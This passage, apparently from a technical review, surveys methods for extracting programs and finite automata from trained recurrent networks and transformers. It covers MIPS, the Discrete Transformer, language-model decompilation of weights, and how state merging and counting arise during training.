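| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The remaining digits are 0. The output bits, read from the bottom up, are `1010`, which is 10 in decimal. This run visits all four states, counting the start state.

### From lookup table to formula

Once every hidden vector has a label, the update is a table with a row for each combination of old label and input. MIPS looks for a formula that reproduces the table.

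For bits, MIPS can always list the truth-table rows in which the result is 1 and join them with "or". If the result depends only on how many inputs are 1, MIPS can also write a formula using their sum, and it keeps the shorter of the two. Listing rows would take four clauses for the new carry, but the formula using the sum is `carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1`.

For integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula and rounds its coefficients. If that fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols, which can be variables, constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication, remainder, and a few operations on a single number, such as the absolute value. A formula has to reproduce 100 data points exactly. If none does, MIPS inserts a placeholder, so the program runs but gives wrong answers.

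### Thirty-two of 62 tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers into a new list. A task counted as solved if MIPS produced a program that was 100% accurate. MIPS solved 32 of them, and the results depended heavily on the type of formula:

| Search for the formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean (bits) | 15 | 10 |
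| Brute-force symbolic search | 27 | 5 |
| Not expected to work | 2 | 0 |

Eleven of the 17 linear tasks that MIPS solved involve either summing the last few numbers or repeating a number from a few steps back. MIPS is therefore close to reliable when the network is linear, but it rarely succeeds when it has to search for the formula.

Michaud and colleagues removed the tasks that the recurrent networks failed to learn, leaving 62. This is reasonable in a test of extraction, but it means 32 out of 62 is not the success rate for getting a program from examples.

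Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024. It solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo got three attempts per task and one example, a list of ten numbers with the corresponding output list, while the networks were trained on up to 82 million samples. Michaud and colleagues say that the benchmark can never show that MIPS outperforms language models, only that MIPS can solve some tasks on which a language model fails. The comparison is also too old to show how current models would perform.

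### Noisy tables and continuous values

Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons for failure. The first is noise in the lookup table. On one task, the network has to output the absolute value of the current number minus the absolute value of the previous one. Its hidden vectors almost form a lattice, but distortions give a few table entries the wrong integer. A person could still guess the rule from the table, but MIPS rejects the correct formula because it doesn't match every entry. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 100 random ones are all correct is 37%.

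An advantage of this strictness is that MIPS fails visibly when such conflicts occur, whereas Wang and colleagues' majority vote hides them. The strictness also means that some of MIPS's failures are near misses.

The second reason is that the hidden state may not be discrete. In the majority tasks, the network outputs the most frequent number so far, and Michaud and colleagues attribute the failures to networks storing information in continuous values. They don't describe these values, but if a network stored the share of 1s in the list so far, for example, it would need the values 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on. For lists of up to ten numbers, the largest spacing that fits all of these is 1/2520. A lattice this fine would be undetectable in a noisy network, and a program based on it would be unreadable. MIPS could easily have found a count of 1s minus 0s, but training doesn't have to produce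 one.

These two reasons probably don't cover every failure. For the running maximum, the network had one hidden unit and almost no error, yet MIPS didn't find the program. With the available operations, a formula for the larger of two numbers seems to need more than six symbols, so it may have been too long for the search to reach.

### What the proof in Dafny covers

One benefit of a program is that a computer can prove things about it. Michaud and colleagues did this for the adder by translating the Python program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They stated what the program should return and added facts that remain true on every pass through the loop, such as how the carry depends on the previous digits. Dafny then proved that the output always equals the sum of the two inputs.

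The proof covers inputs of exactly ten bits, and the addition wraps around, so 1,023 + 1 gives 0. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) pairs of such inputs, so running the Python program on all of them would establish the same result. But a similar proof could cover input lengths for which testing every pair is impossible.

The proof applies to the Dafny translation but not to the network, which computes with real numbers and could err on a pair that the test batch missed. For ten-bit inputs, running the network on all of the roughly one million pairs, about 16 times as many as in a test batch, would rule this out. Longer inputs would require a proof that every update takes a hidden vector near one cluster to a vector near the correct next cluster. Such a proof would show that the state map holds even when the states are slightly disturbed, as in Casey's theorem.

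### Two correct programs from one network

For the sum of the last five numbers, Michaud and colleagues show two programs from the same network, one extracted without the normalizations and one with them. Here x is the current input, and the right-hand sides use the old values of the variables:

| | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a = 198, b = −11, c = −3, d = 483, e = 0 | all 0 |
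| New a | c − b + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | e − b − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | 483 − (new d) | sum of all five new values |

The second program is a *shift register*, which stores the last five numbers, moves each along one place at every step and adds them up. The first program is also correct, though it looks like nonsense. After the inputs 3, 1 and 4, both programs output 8, but the first program's variables are 194, −2, 1, 475 and 1, while the shift register's are 4, 1, 3, 0 and 0.

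Feeding the first program a single 1 followed by 0s shows what its variables mean. Write x₀ for the latest input, x₁ for the one before it, and so on:

- a = 198 − x₁ − x₂
- b = x₀ + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 11
- c = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3
- d = 483 − (x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)
- e = x₁ + x₄

These five values determine the last five inputs. For example, x₀ is 480 − c − d. The two programs therefore hold the same information in different coordinates, with arbitrary offsets such as 198 and 483.

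The network is a shift register in the sense that it keeps five independent pieces of information and loses each input after five steps. Both programs have these properties, and normalization only makes the properties visible. Asking which program the network really runs would be misleading, since neither program's variables have to match individual hidden units.

These properties also follow from the task. The network has five hidden units and is linear apart from constant terms. Any exact linear solution needs at least five units, because each of the last five inputs affects the outputs differently. As with weighted automata, two minimal linear systems with the same outputs differ only in their coordinates. So every five-unit linear network that computes this sum exactly is a shift register in some basis, and someone who knew only its size, its linearity and its outputs could have written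 the same program.

The trained network only approximates such a system. Its average test loss of about 0.009 corresponds to a typical error of 0.13 per output, which disappears when the outputs are rounded and is absent from the program.

The search for the smallest network has a similar effect on other tasks. A network with no spare capacity has few ways to solve the task, so a short correct program has a good chance of describing what the network does. A larger network trained on the same task could have redundant states or use another method. Success with MIPS on the smallest networks is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary networks learn.

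### When the program and the network differ

Even a minimal network can compute something differently from the program extracted from it. In the bitwise AND task, for example, the output is 1 only if both current input bits are 1. The network is linear with one hidden unit, and no linear function computes AND exactly. It can approximate AND by averaging the two bits and subtracting 0.25, which gives −0.25, 0.25 or 0.75 for zero, one or two 1s. These round to the correct answers 0, 0 and 1. Every output is off by 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.0303. Michaud and colleagues report exactly this loss, so the network almost certainly computes AND this way.

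Their program for AND has no average. It uses two bits, which a six-clause logical formula and a shorter one update, and so has four states:

| State (a, b) | Current pair of inputs | Previous pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | two 0s | any |
| 1, 1 | two 1s | any |
| 1, 0 | one 0 and one 1 | two 0s, or none yet |
| 0, 0 | one 0 and one 1 | anything else |

The last two states are redundant because both output 0 and the same input takes both to the same next state. AND needs only two states, and the average has three values. MIPS assumes the number of clusters is a power of two, so it probably split one of the three natural groups using a faint trace of the previous input. The program is correct on every input, but its memory of the previous pair seems to come from the extraction.

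If there are b bits, MIPS tries all (2ᵇ)! ways of assigning bit strings to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits and 40,320 for three. The assignment affects only how the program divides each state into variables, not which hidden vectors belong together or how the network moves between clusters. For instance, a program for the same four-state adder could store the output bit and whether it differs from the carry, but it would be longer.

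A network that adds correctly must have an adder's four states, so finding them is no surprise. The parallelogram, unlike the length of the code, could establish the stronger claim that the network stores a separate carry bit. In eight of the 24 assignments, each bit corresponds to one pair of parallel sides, so changing that bit always moves the hidden vector in the same direction or its exact opposite. If the shortest program uses one of those eight, the network's geometry supports the same division into variables. But Michaud and colleagues found that clusters for bits sometimes have no such regular shape, in which case only the preference for short code supports the division.

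### A transformer designed for extraction

MIPS extracts code from ordinary but very small recurrent networks. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a network designed to be easy to turn into code. This *Discrete Transformer* applies the idea of a discrete bottleneck to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer uses components called attention heads to let each position in the sequence use information from earlier positions, rather than updating a hidden state symbol by symbol.

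An ordinary transformer mixes many pieces of information in shared vectors. The Discrete Transformer keeps a list of separate numbers at each position, and each component adds a new number to the list without changing the old ones. There are two kinds of component:

- **An attention head** picks one position and copies a number from it. It does no arithmetic.
- **A small feedforward network** picks two numbers from the list at its own position and computes a new number from them.

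As a temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 during training, these choices gradually change from weighted mixtures to selections of a single item. The final output is a weighted sum of the numbers on the list.

Zhang and colleagues then extract each component separately. For each attention head, they test whether it copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. For each small network, they use symbolic regression to find a formula. Finally, they trace the calculation back from the output and drop numbers that have little or no weight in it.

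On the parity of the last two bits, the raw program has coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.61 and fetches the previous bit twice. After simplification and rounding, it becomes

yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁,

which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. On bits, |xₜ − xₜ₋₁| gives the same answers, so the task alone doesn't determine the formula.

The comparison with MIPS covers 24 tasks with integer values. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of them, and Zhang and colleagues credit MIPS with 21. (This includes the larger and the smaller of the last two numbers, which are not in MIPS's published results.) The four imperfect programs were:

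| Task | Discrete Transformer | MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 98% | failed |
| Binary division by 3 | 67% | failed |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 2% | failed |

The comparison includes only these three of the 30 tasks MIPS failed, so it shows that the Discrete Transformer can solve most of the tasks MIPS solved but gives little evidence about how it would do on the tasks MIPS failed.

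The two networks also solve somewhat different problems. On tasks that require memory, such as computing the parity of all bits so far, the transformer receives the earlier outputs in its context, so it only has to combine the previous output with the current bit. A recurrent network has to maintain that information in its hidden state.

The clearest gain is on five tasks with continuous values, including an exponential moving average, the height of a falling object and a damped oscillator. The extracted programs use real numbers throughout, so they need no lattice. Their typical errors ranged from 0.0000004 for the moving average to 0.009 for the falling object. MIPS can't handle these tasks because the hidden values don't reduce to integers.

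Zhang and colleagues also show that the design can determine which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally computes it with small feedforward networks. Without those, it learned an attention head that picks the larger number directly. In another task, which simulates a spring, the network usually learned

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ.

When they hid the last two outputs, it learned

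yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁.

Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so the two programs agree on all inputs if they start from consistent values. They use different parts of the past, however, which comparing outputs could never reveal but the extracted code can, because each line corresponds to a component of the network. The code can also contain the network's redundancy. A network with four layers, four heads and four small networks per layer produced 78 lines of code for the sum of two numbers. Penalizing the output weights during training cut this to 22 lines.

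This close correspondence severely limits what each component can do, and Zhang and colleagues note that longer sequences may require more layers to carry information along them. Their method can't be applied to a transformer already trained in the ordinary way.

### Language models that turn weights into code

A language model can also read a network's weights and write the program itself. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tried this on a network that plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights and the game's source code. The models could analyse the weights with Python but could not run the network or simulate the game. Each wrote a Python program within about six minutes, and both programs chose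 the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

They described the network in the same way. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there, all without using information about the bricks.

Goworek and colleagues also had the models decompile three other Breakout networks, two of which played badly, scoring 14 and 1 compared with about 503 for the first network. The programs again matched the networks in every tested state. The models must therefore have worked from the weights, since a program based only on the game's rules would have played differently.

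But these networks were unusually easy to decompile. They were feedforward, with no hidden state carried between steps, and language models had written their weights directly, without training. In the first network, which Astra wrote, only about 4% of the weights were nonzero, and many of the units worked as on–off switches. A Breakout network trained by reinforcement learning had almost no zero weights. Goworek and colleagues conclude that the written networks are compiled programs, so decompiling them recovers a design that already existed.

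Trained networks gave weaker results in a related test. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and asked Astra what the games were. Astra recovered the board layout but mostly missed how the games worked, including what each action did.

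## How a finite machine forms during training

Extraction methods mostly start from a finished network. By Casey's theorem, a network that stays correct under noise must divide its hidden-state space into regions that act as states, but the theorem doesn't explain how training produces those regions from random weights. One way to find out is to save the network at intervals during training and extract a machine from each copy. Wang and colleagues did this in 2017, but they fixed the number of clusters in advance and minimized each extracted machine, so their results couldn't show whether the network was gaining or losing internal states. State merging doesn't require the number of states to be chosen in advance.

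### Merging the nodes of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis start with a machine that has a separate state for every prefix in a sample of strings, and then shrink it:

1. Sample strings of ten symbols, half of them random and half from the language. Run the trained network on them and record its hidden vector and its answer after every prefix.
2. Build a *prefix tree*, with one node per prefix and an arrow for each added symbol. The strings `10` and `11` give four nodes: the empty prefix, `1`, `10` and `11`.
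3. Merge two nodes if they have the same label and the cosine of the angle between their hidden vectors is above 1 − κ. The usual setting, κ = 0.01, requires an angle of less than about 8 degrees. The merged node keeps the arrows of both nodes and the vector of one.
4. Minimize the result.

The tree has no loops, so it rejects every string outside the sample. Merging states creates loops. In parity, for example, merging `1` with `10` turns the arrow between them into a loop on `0`.

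The label check alone would allow bad merges, such as `0` with `1` in grammar 5. Only the angle between their hidden vectors can prevent that merge.

The threshold makes sense for a network whose tanh units are *saturated*, meaning close to −1 or 1. If 100 units are fully saturated, two different hidden vectors have opposite signs on at least one unit, so their cosine is at most 0.98 and the rule never merges them. Merrill and Tsilivis prove a version of this for nearly saturated networks. For 100 units and κ = 0.01, their result requires each hidden vector, scaled to length 1, to be within about 0.03 of its saturated version. They didn't need to measure this distance in their experiments, because a small κ followed by minimization worked.

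The state-merging experiments used Elman networks with 100 units, each trained on 100,000 strings from a Tomita grammar. With a sample of 300 strings, state merging produced the correct DFA in all five runs for grammars 1 to 6 and in three of five for grammar 7, where accuracy averaged 99.6%. K-means with 20 clusters also recovered the first six grammars but reached only 57% on grammar 7, so state merging did better on only one grammar. The networks made no mistakes on held-out strings, so these results can't distinguish a DFA's accuracy on the grammar from its fidelity to the network.

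On grammar 2, κ = 0.5 merged too many states and gave a machine that accepts only the empty string. At κ = 0.4 the machine was almost minimal, and at 0.01 it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimization removed. A small κ is therefore safer, because minimization can't undo a wrong merge.

As the sample grew, the minimized DFA shrank to the correct size for grammars 1 to 6. For grammar 7, it first reached the correct size at 135 strings but still sometimes had extra states at 500. Smaller samples probably gave larger machines because a small tree has many nodes with missing arrows. The method treats a missing arrow as a rejection, so an unfinished node looks different from a finished one.

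### Training past perfect accuracy

All the networks reached 100% accuracy on the development set within one or two epochs, and Merrill and Tsilivis trained them for about 20 more. Two copies of the grammar 6 network, saved after 2 and 20 epochs, both classified the whole development set correctly, but the later one yielded the correct DFA from far fewer strings. For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states before minimization tended to fall as training continued, apart from some sudden jumps upwards. Merrill and Tsilivis call this decrease *implicit merging*. It can't come from the hidden vectors shrinking, because the cosine similarity used to compare them doesn't depend on their length.

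Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that saturation causes states to merge. Their networks' weights grew during training, which pushes tanh units towards −1 and 1, and a network with infinitely large weights is a DFA. This may well explain the merging in their networks, but it can't explain every case, since states also merge in networks whose units have no upper limit.

### Few states, then a tree, then a finite machine

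In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden ReLU units on parity. The training set contained all strings of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 strings. After training, the network's loss was close to zero even on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

They extracted a machine after every epoch. Each training string's hidden vector counts as a state, and two vectors count as the same state if the distance between them is less than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors. Labels play no part in the merging. The machine went through three stages:

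- **A few states with random outputs.** The initial weights are small, so the hidden vector depends little on the input.
- **A complete tree.** Nearly every training string has its own state. The machine fits the training data but has no rule for longer strings.
- **A finite machine.** At about the time the training loss reaches zero, states begin to merge until every arrow leads to an existing state. The loss on long strings then drops suddenly, at all lengths at once.

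The last stage isn't an effect of all the vectors moving closer together, because the average distance between them never fell during training.

Van Rossem and Saxe write that the finite machine must be correct if the training data include all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton, which is two for parity. That condition is too weak, because a machine that tracks parity for ten symbols and then always outputs 0 also agrees with parity on all strings of up to two symbols. Their conclusion does hold for parity if every state of the learned machine contains at least one string of nine symbols or fewer. Adding a symbol to that string gives another training string, so the training data cover every arrow in the machine, and zero training error means that every arrow leads to a state with the right output.

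This argument applies to the extracted machine. The network's vectors only nearly coincide, so the network behaves like the machine only as long as the small differences between vectors don't grow. The test on 10,000 symbols is good evidence that these differences don't grow.

### When two states merge

Many vectors in a 100-dimensional space seem unlikely to end up in the same place by chance. Van Rossem and Saxe propose an explanation based on continuity, which means that nearby hidden vectors give similar outputs. Suppose two prefixes should always lead to the same outputs, and the network already gives the right outputs for one of them. Gradient descent can then correct the other prefix's outputs by moving its vector towards the vector of the first.

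To work out when this happens, they consider two hidden vectors that start close together and have N continuations in the training data. They treat the vectors as free to move, and do the same for the functions that turn a vector into an output after each continuation. Training then takes the squared distance between the vectors to

A/2 + √(A²/4 + N·r·T), where A = D − N·r·S.

- D is the squared distance at the start.
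- S measures how strongly the outputs depend on that distance. It is the squared difference between the two outputs divided by D, averaged over the continuations.
- T is the squared difference between the two target outputs, also averaged over the continuations.
- r is the learning rate of the hidden vectors divided by the learning rate of the output functions.

If the targets differ on any continuation, T and the final distance are both positive, so the pair can't merge. If the targets always agree, T is 0 and the formula gives A when A is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, if D is 0.04 and N·r·S is 0.01, the vectors stop at a squared distance of 0.03. If N·r·S is 0.10 instead, they merge.

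The next step is to estimate D and S. Let G be the average factor by which one update changes the distance between two hidden vectors at the start of training. With small initial weights, G is less than 1. Roughly, D is then proportional to Gᵐ, where m is the length of the shorter prefix, and S is proportional to Gⁿ, where n is the length of the shortest continuation. Two prefixes whose targets always agree therefore merge if

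C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. In the parity data the shortest continuation is the empty one, so n = 0 and the right-hand side is N divided by Gᵐ.

Small initial weights help because they make G smaller, so the two vectors start closer together. Longer prefixes help because each additional update brings the vectors closer. More data help because each output function receives only a 1/N share of the training signal, so the outputs adjust slowly and the vectors have more time to move.

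Longer prefixes have fewer continuations within the ten-symbol limit. Two prefixes of length 2 share 511 continuations, while two of length 8 share only 7. Even so, with G = 0.1, the right-hand side rises from about 51,000 at length 2 to 700 million at length 8.

The formula probably exaggerates the effect of N. S is an average over the continuations, so N·S is a sum over them, and when G is small, the shortest continuations contribute almost all of that sum. Adding many long continuations would then change little for a given pair. A larger data set could still help by including longer prefixes.

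The model makes other simplifications too:

- It lets each hidden vector and each output function change independently, although in a recurrent network the same weights compute all of them.
- It treats the output functions as linear near the two vectors. For pairs that merged, the next term in the approximation was on average at least ten times smaller than the linear one.
- It follows one pair at a time and ignores noise, regularization and the rest of the network's behaviour.
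- It assumes that every continuation of one prefix in the data also follows the other.

The last assumption is the most awkward. When strings are limited to ten symbols, it holds only for prefixes of equal length, because a shorter prefix can have longer continuations. But merging prefixes of equal length never creates a loop, and a finite machine needs loops to handle strings of any length. It therefore has to merge prefixes of different lengths, which the assumption doesn't cover.

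The model also fails to explain the tree, since it predicts that the distance between two merging vectors only shrinks. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore add a second model in which the two vectors can move at different speeds, so the distance between them can grow before they settle in the same place. The vector for a longer prefix should move faster, because the network has applied the same weights more times to compute it. In the experiment, merging pairs whose prefixes differed more in length moved apart first more often.

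### Which pairs merged

All 103,460 pairs of prefixes that merged agreed on every possible future output. This gives the theory little support, because any other explanation of merging would predict the same result. A network with almost no training error could hardly merge prefixes with different futures, since in parity such prefixes already have different target outputs, and a single hidden vector can't produce both.

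The pairs that didn't merge are a better test of the theory. As it predicts, pairs merged only above a minimum prefix length. But many pairs above that length that agreed on parity never merged, perhaps because their vectors never came close enough to interact. About 1.05 million pairs of training strings agree on parity, so if the 103,460 merged pairs come from a single run, only about one in ten merged.

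The final machine therefore had far more than two states. Minimization reduced it to the even–odd DFA.

### The redundant machine and the minimal machine

The redundant machine describes the inside of the network better than the minimal one does. The minimal machine fits every network that solves parity, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The redundant machine also shows which prefixes share a hidden vector, which can differ between two networks with identical outputs. However, it depends on how close two vectors have to be to count as one state.

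The one-number parity network shows how much this matters. The magnitude of its hidden value grows with every symbol, but by less each time. On strings of up to ten symbols, different merging rules give:

| Two hidden values are the same state if | States before minimizing | States after |
|---|---|---|
| they differ by less than 0.1% of the standard deviation | 11 | 2 |
| they differ by less than 1% of the standard deviation | 7 | 2 |
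| they differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation | 5 | 2 |
| their labels match and their cosine is above 0.99 | 2 | 2 |

The extra states in the first three rows count the first few symbols. The hidden value contains this count, but the count doesn't affect the outputs. The extra states disappear in the last row because the cosine of two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The number of redundant states therefore means little without the rule used to find them.

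Merrill and Tsilivis's networks already classified strings of 200 symbols correctly before the number of states stopped falling, so the later *implicit merging* did not cause them to generalize. To generalize, a network needs only enough merges to close every loop. Further merging makes the internal machine smaller without changing its answers.

Redundant states are common in other networks too. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) studied 1,350 networks trained on 59 regular languages, including Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs. They clustered the hidden vectors and measured how often a cluster mixed vectors from different states of the minimal automaton. K-means usually needed at least four times as many clusters as the automaton has states to keep the mixing low. With eight times as many, 58% of the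 networks had no mixed clusters. The automata they extracted from such unmixed clusters had redundant states and minimized to the correct automata.

Dividing the vectors into more clusters makes unmixed clusters easier to get, so these results aren't proof that every extra cluster is a separate state in the network. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case in which one clustering method found up to 1,500 clusters among about 2,500 vectors. Their measurements during training are stronger evidence. In the examples they plot, clusters became less mixed as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. ReLU networks had the most mixing on average, perhaps because their units can't saturate at an upper limit.

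Training with noise doesn't necessarily remove redundant states, and those states can be stable. Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained a network with noise on grammar 3, and it formed eight tight clusters, which minimize to five states. When they added noise to a hidden vector, the network returned to the expected clusters within a few symbols. Networks trained this way stayed 100% accurate on strings of a million symbols, although no training string was longer than 100 symbols. MIPS looks for the smallest network that solves a task, which leaves less room for redundant states.

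### When no finite machine forms

A network can fit its training data perfectly without forming a finite machine. Van Rossem and Saxe trained parity networks with different amounts of data and different initial weight scales, and all of them fitted their training data. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the network kept the full tree and was about 50% accurate on strings of 100 symbols, no better than guessing. Past a sharp threshold in data and weight scale, the number of states fell and accuracy on these strings jumped to 100%.

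The test behind that boundary used only 30 strings per network, and failures can first appear beyond 100 symbols. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025) studies languages that consist of infinite sequences and that finite automata can recognise. Networks generalized perfectly or almost perfectly to longer sequences on 92.6% of the tasks. On two tasks, accuracy was perfect up to lengths of about 300 and 345, then fell to 50%. Validation accuracy on both had been unstable during training.

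Van Rossem and Saxe also trained networks on random automata with up to seven states and describe the results as consistently similar to those for parity, but they show only one example and give no success rate. These networks started from smaller weights than the parity network did. So did a parity network with tanh units, which also behaved similarly. This fits the theory, but it also means the result depends on a suitable choice of initial weights.

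Training can even move a network away from a finite machine. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, studied linear recurrent networks in which each symbol reflects the hidden vector one or more times and then adds another vector to it. The reflections alone can represent parity exactly. They can also track the position of an item while the symbols shuffle a row of five. Howe trained networks on sequences of 32 symbols, which they learned perfectly, and measured the median accuracy at position 512:

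| Task | Ordinary network | Trained without the added vector | Added vector removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Position among five items | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Counting modulo 3 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

On the first two tasks, the ordinary network had learned the right machine in its reflections, but the added vector made it drift away from that machine on long inputs. When Howe started training from an exact solution with the added vector set to zero, the vector grew and the network lost its accuracy on long sequences. Removing the vector works less well when the network has more reflections than it needs, and Howe has no explanation for the failure on counting modulo 3. The work is a single-author preprint on one small architecture, so it needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, extraction from the ordinary network would miss a machine that is present,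 while extraction after removing the vector would describe a modified network.

### The test on transformers

Van Rossem and Saxe also looked for merging in a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96. They counted distinct attention patterns, which record how much each position draws on the others, and distinct hidden vectors. The number of attention patterns rose and then fell, as the number of states did in the recurrent network. The hidden vectors did not merge this way. Results for addition were similar.

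The count of attention patterns is fragile evidence because it depends heavily on the distance cutoff, which was set at 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training. At every epoch, a much larger cutoff made all the patterns count as one, and a much smaller cutoff made them all count as different. Even a reliable count wouldn't make the patterns states of an automaton. In a recurrent network, merging two hidden vectors creates a loop because the same update function applies at every step. An ordinary transformer has no such update from one symbol to the next, so merging its attention patterns doesn't give it a rule for longer inputs.

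Transformers also have trouble with parity on long inputs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that transformers generalized well to longer strings on counting and majority tasks, but not on a version of parity that also limits the number of `a`s.

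## Networks that behave like finite machines but compute continuously

A trained network can match a finite machine over a long range of inputs without settling into a fixed set of internal states. The best-studied case is counting. To recognize strings of n `a`s followed by n `b`s (n ≥ 1), a network has to compare two lengths, which no DFA can do for every n. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) explain in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* how an LSTM can do it with a single number.

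### A counter in the cell state

At each step, an LSTM computes three gates, f, i and o, which lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate value u between −1 and 1. All four depend on the current symbol and on h, the vector that the LSTM passes to its output layer. For a single unit, the update is

c′ = f·c + i·u

h′ = o·tanh(c′)

where c is the cell state. When f and i are both 1, the unit simply adds u to c. If u is 1 for an `a` and −1 for a `b`, then c is the number of `a`s minus the number of `b`s.

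The count alone would accept `abab`, so the network also needs a small finite memory. Weiss and colleagues combine the counter with three states: reading `a`s, reading `b`s, and rejected. The machine accepts when it is reading `b`s and the count is 0. On `aaabbb` it runs like this:

| Symbol read | Phase | Cell state c | tanh(c) | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | reading `a`s | 0 | 0 | no |
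| a | reading `a`s | 1 | 0.762 | no |
| a | reading `a`s | 2 | 0.964 | no |
| a | reading `a`s | 3 | 0.995 | no |
| b | reading `b`s | 2 | 0.964 | no |
| b | reading `b`s | 1 | 0.762 | no |
| b | reading `b`s | 0 | 0 | yes |

One more `b` would take the count to −1, and an `a` would move the machine to *rejected* for good.

The output layer only receives the squeezed value tanh(c). *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) points out that this value saturates long before the count is complete, which leaves the classifier with little information about the count. If an extraction method clusters h and leaves out c, all counts above about 5 land on nearly the same point, and an unlimited counter looks like a machine with a handful of states.

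### Why a GRU counts badly

A GRU updates its hidden state by

h′ = z·h + (1 − z)·u

with a gate z between 0 and 1 and a candidate u between −1 and 1. The new value is a weighted average of h and u, so it can never leave the range from −1 to 1. Each update changes h by (1 − z)(u − h), which means that the size of a step depends on where h already is.

If z = 0.9, and u is 1 on an `a` and −1 on a `b`, three `a`s raise h from 0 to 0.100, 0.190 and then 0.271. Three `b`s then lower it to 0.144, 0.030 and −0.073. After 30 `a`s, h is 0.958, but it takes only seven `b`s to bring it back below zero.

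A GRU can compensate by adjusting z and u to the current value of h, but this requires precise intermediate gate values. Weiss and colleagues consider these much harder to find and maintain than the extreme values an LSTM counter uses. They conclude that a GRU can learn to count up to a limit seen in training but won't generalize well beyond it. Networks with tanh units have the same problem. ReLU units have no upper limit, so a ReLU network can count `a`s in one unit and `b`s in another and compare the counts.

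*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) makes the difference precise by letting all the weights grow without limit, so that every gate becomes exactly 0 or 1. On strings of length n, one LSTM cell unit then has at most 2n + 1 possible values, and k units have on the order of nᵏ possible combinations of values. A network with k tanh units has at most 2ᵏ states however long the string is, and GRUs are also limited to finitely many states.

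These results depend on what "finite precision" means. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision ReLU networks with one hidden layer are exactly as powerful as DFAs, whereas Weiss and colleagues place ReLU networks above DFAs. The two papers probably define precision differently. If every number has a fixed number of bits, any network, including an LSTM, is a finite machine. In single precision, a counter that goes up by 1 gets stuck at 16,777,216 because the next whole number has no exact representation. The equivalent DFA would have millions of states, too many to be useful.

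### An automaton that grows with depth

A DFA that accepts these strings only up to n = k needs 2k + 2 states. It has one state for each number of `a`s from 0 to k, one for each number of `b`s still missing from k − 1 down to 0, and one rejecting state. That makes 8 states for k = 3 and 202 for k = 100. The LSTM covers all these cases with one variable, a phase marker and two rules (add 1 and subtract 1).

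The DFA predicts every answer up to depth k, and each state on its accepting paths stands for a definite count. But the diagram doesn't show that the counts lie in order along a line or that the same rule produces all the arrows. Someone who knew only the DFA would predict that the network rejects k + 1 `a`s followed by k + 1 `b`s, but the network may well accept that string.

The way the DFA grows can reveal the language's rule. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied L* to a small LSTM trained on this language and kept all 18 DFAs that L* proposed. As in the balanced-parentheses extraction, successive DFAs handled greater depths. Yellin and Weiss compare each DFA with the next to find the piece that L* added, count how often each piece recurs, and turn the recurring patterns into the rules of a context-free grammar. Here,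 16 of the additions followed the same pattern, an `a` and a matching `b` around the middle of the string.

The method recovered a correct grammar for 10 of 15 languages of this general kind and a partly correct grammar for one more. It had the most trouble when a delimiter could take alternative forms, because L* added the alternatives in separate steps.

The grammar is a better summary than a list of 18 DFAs, but it describes the language rather than the network. Yellin and Weiss present it as an advantage that they can recover the correct grammar even when the network fails on deeper strings. On those strings, the grammar therefore does not match the network's behavior.

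### How the count goes wrong

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units on strings with n up to 100. The LSTM had a visible counter and was correct up to n = 256. Beyond that it rejected the correct strings and accepted strings with one `b` too many. The GRU failed within its training range, where it also accepted an extra `b` for n above 38.

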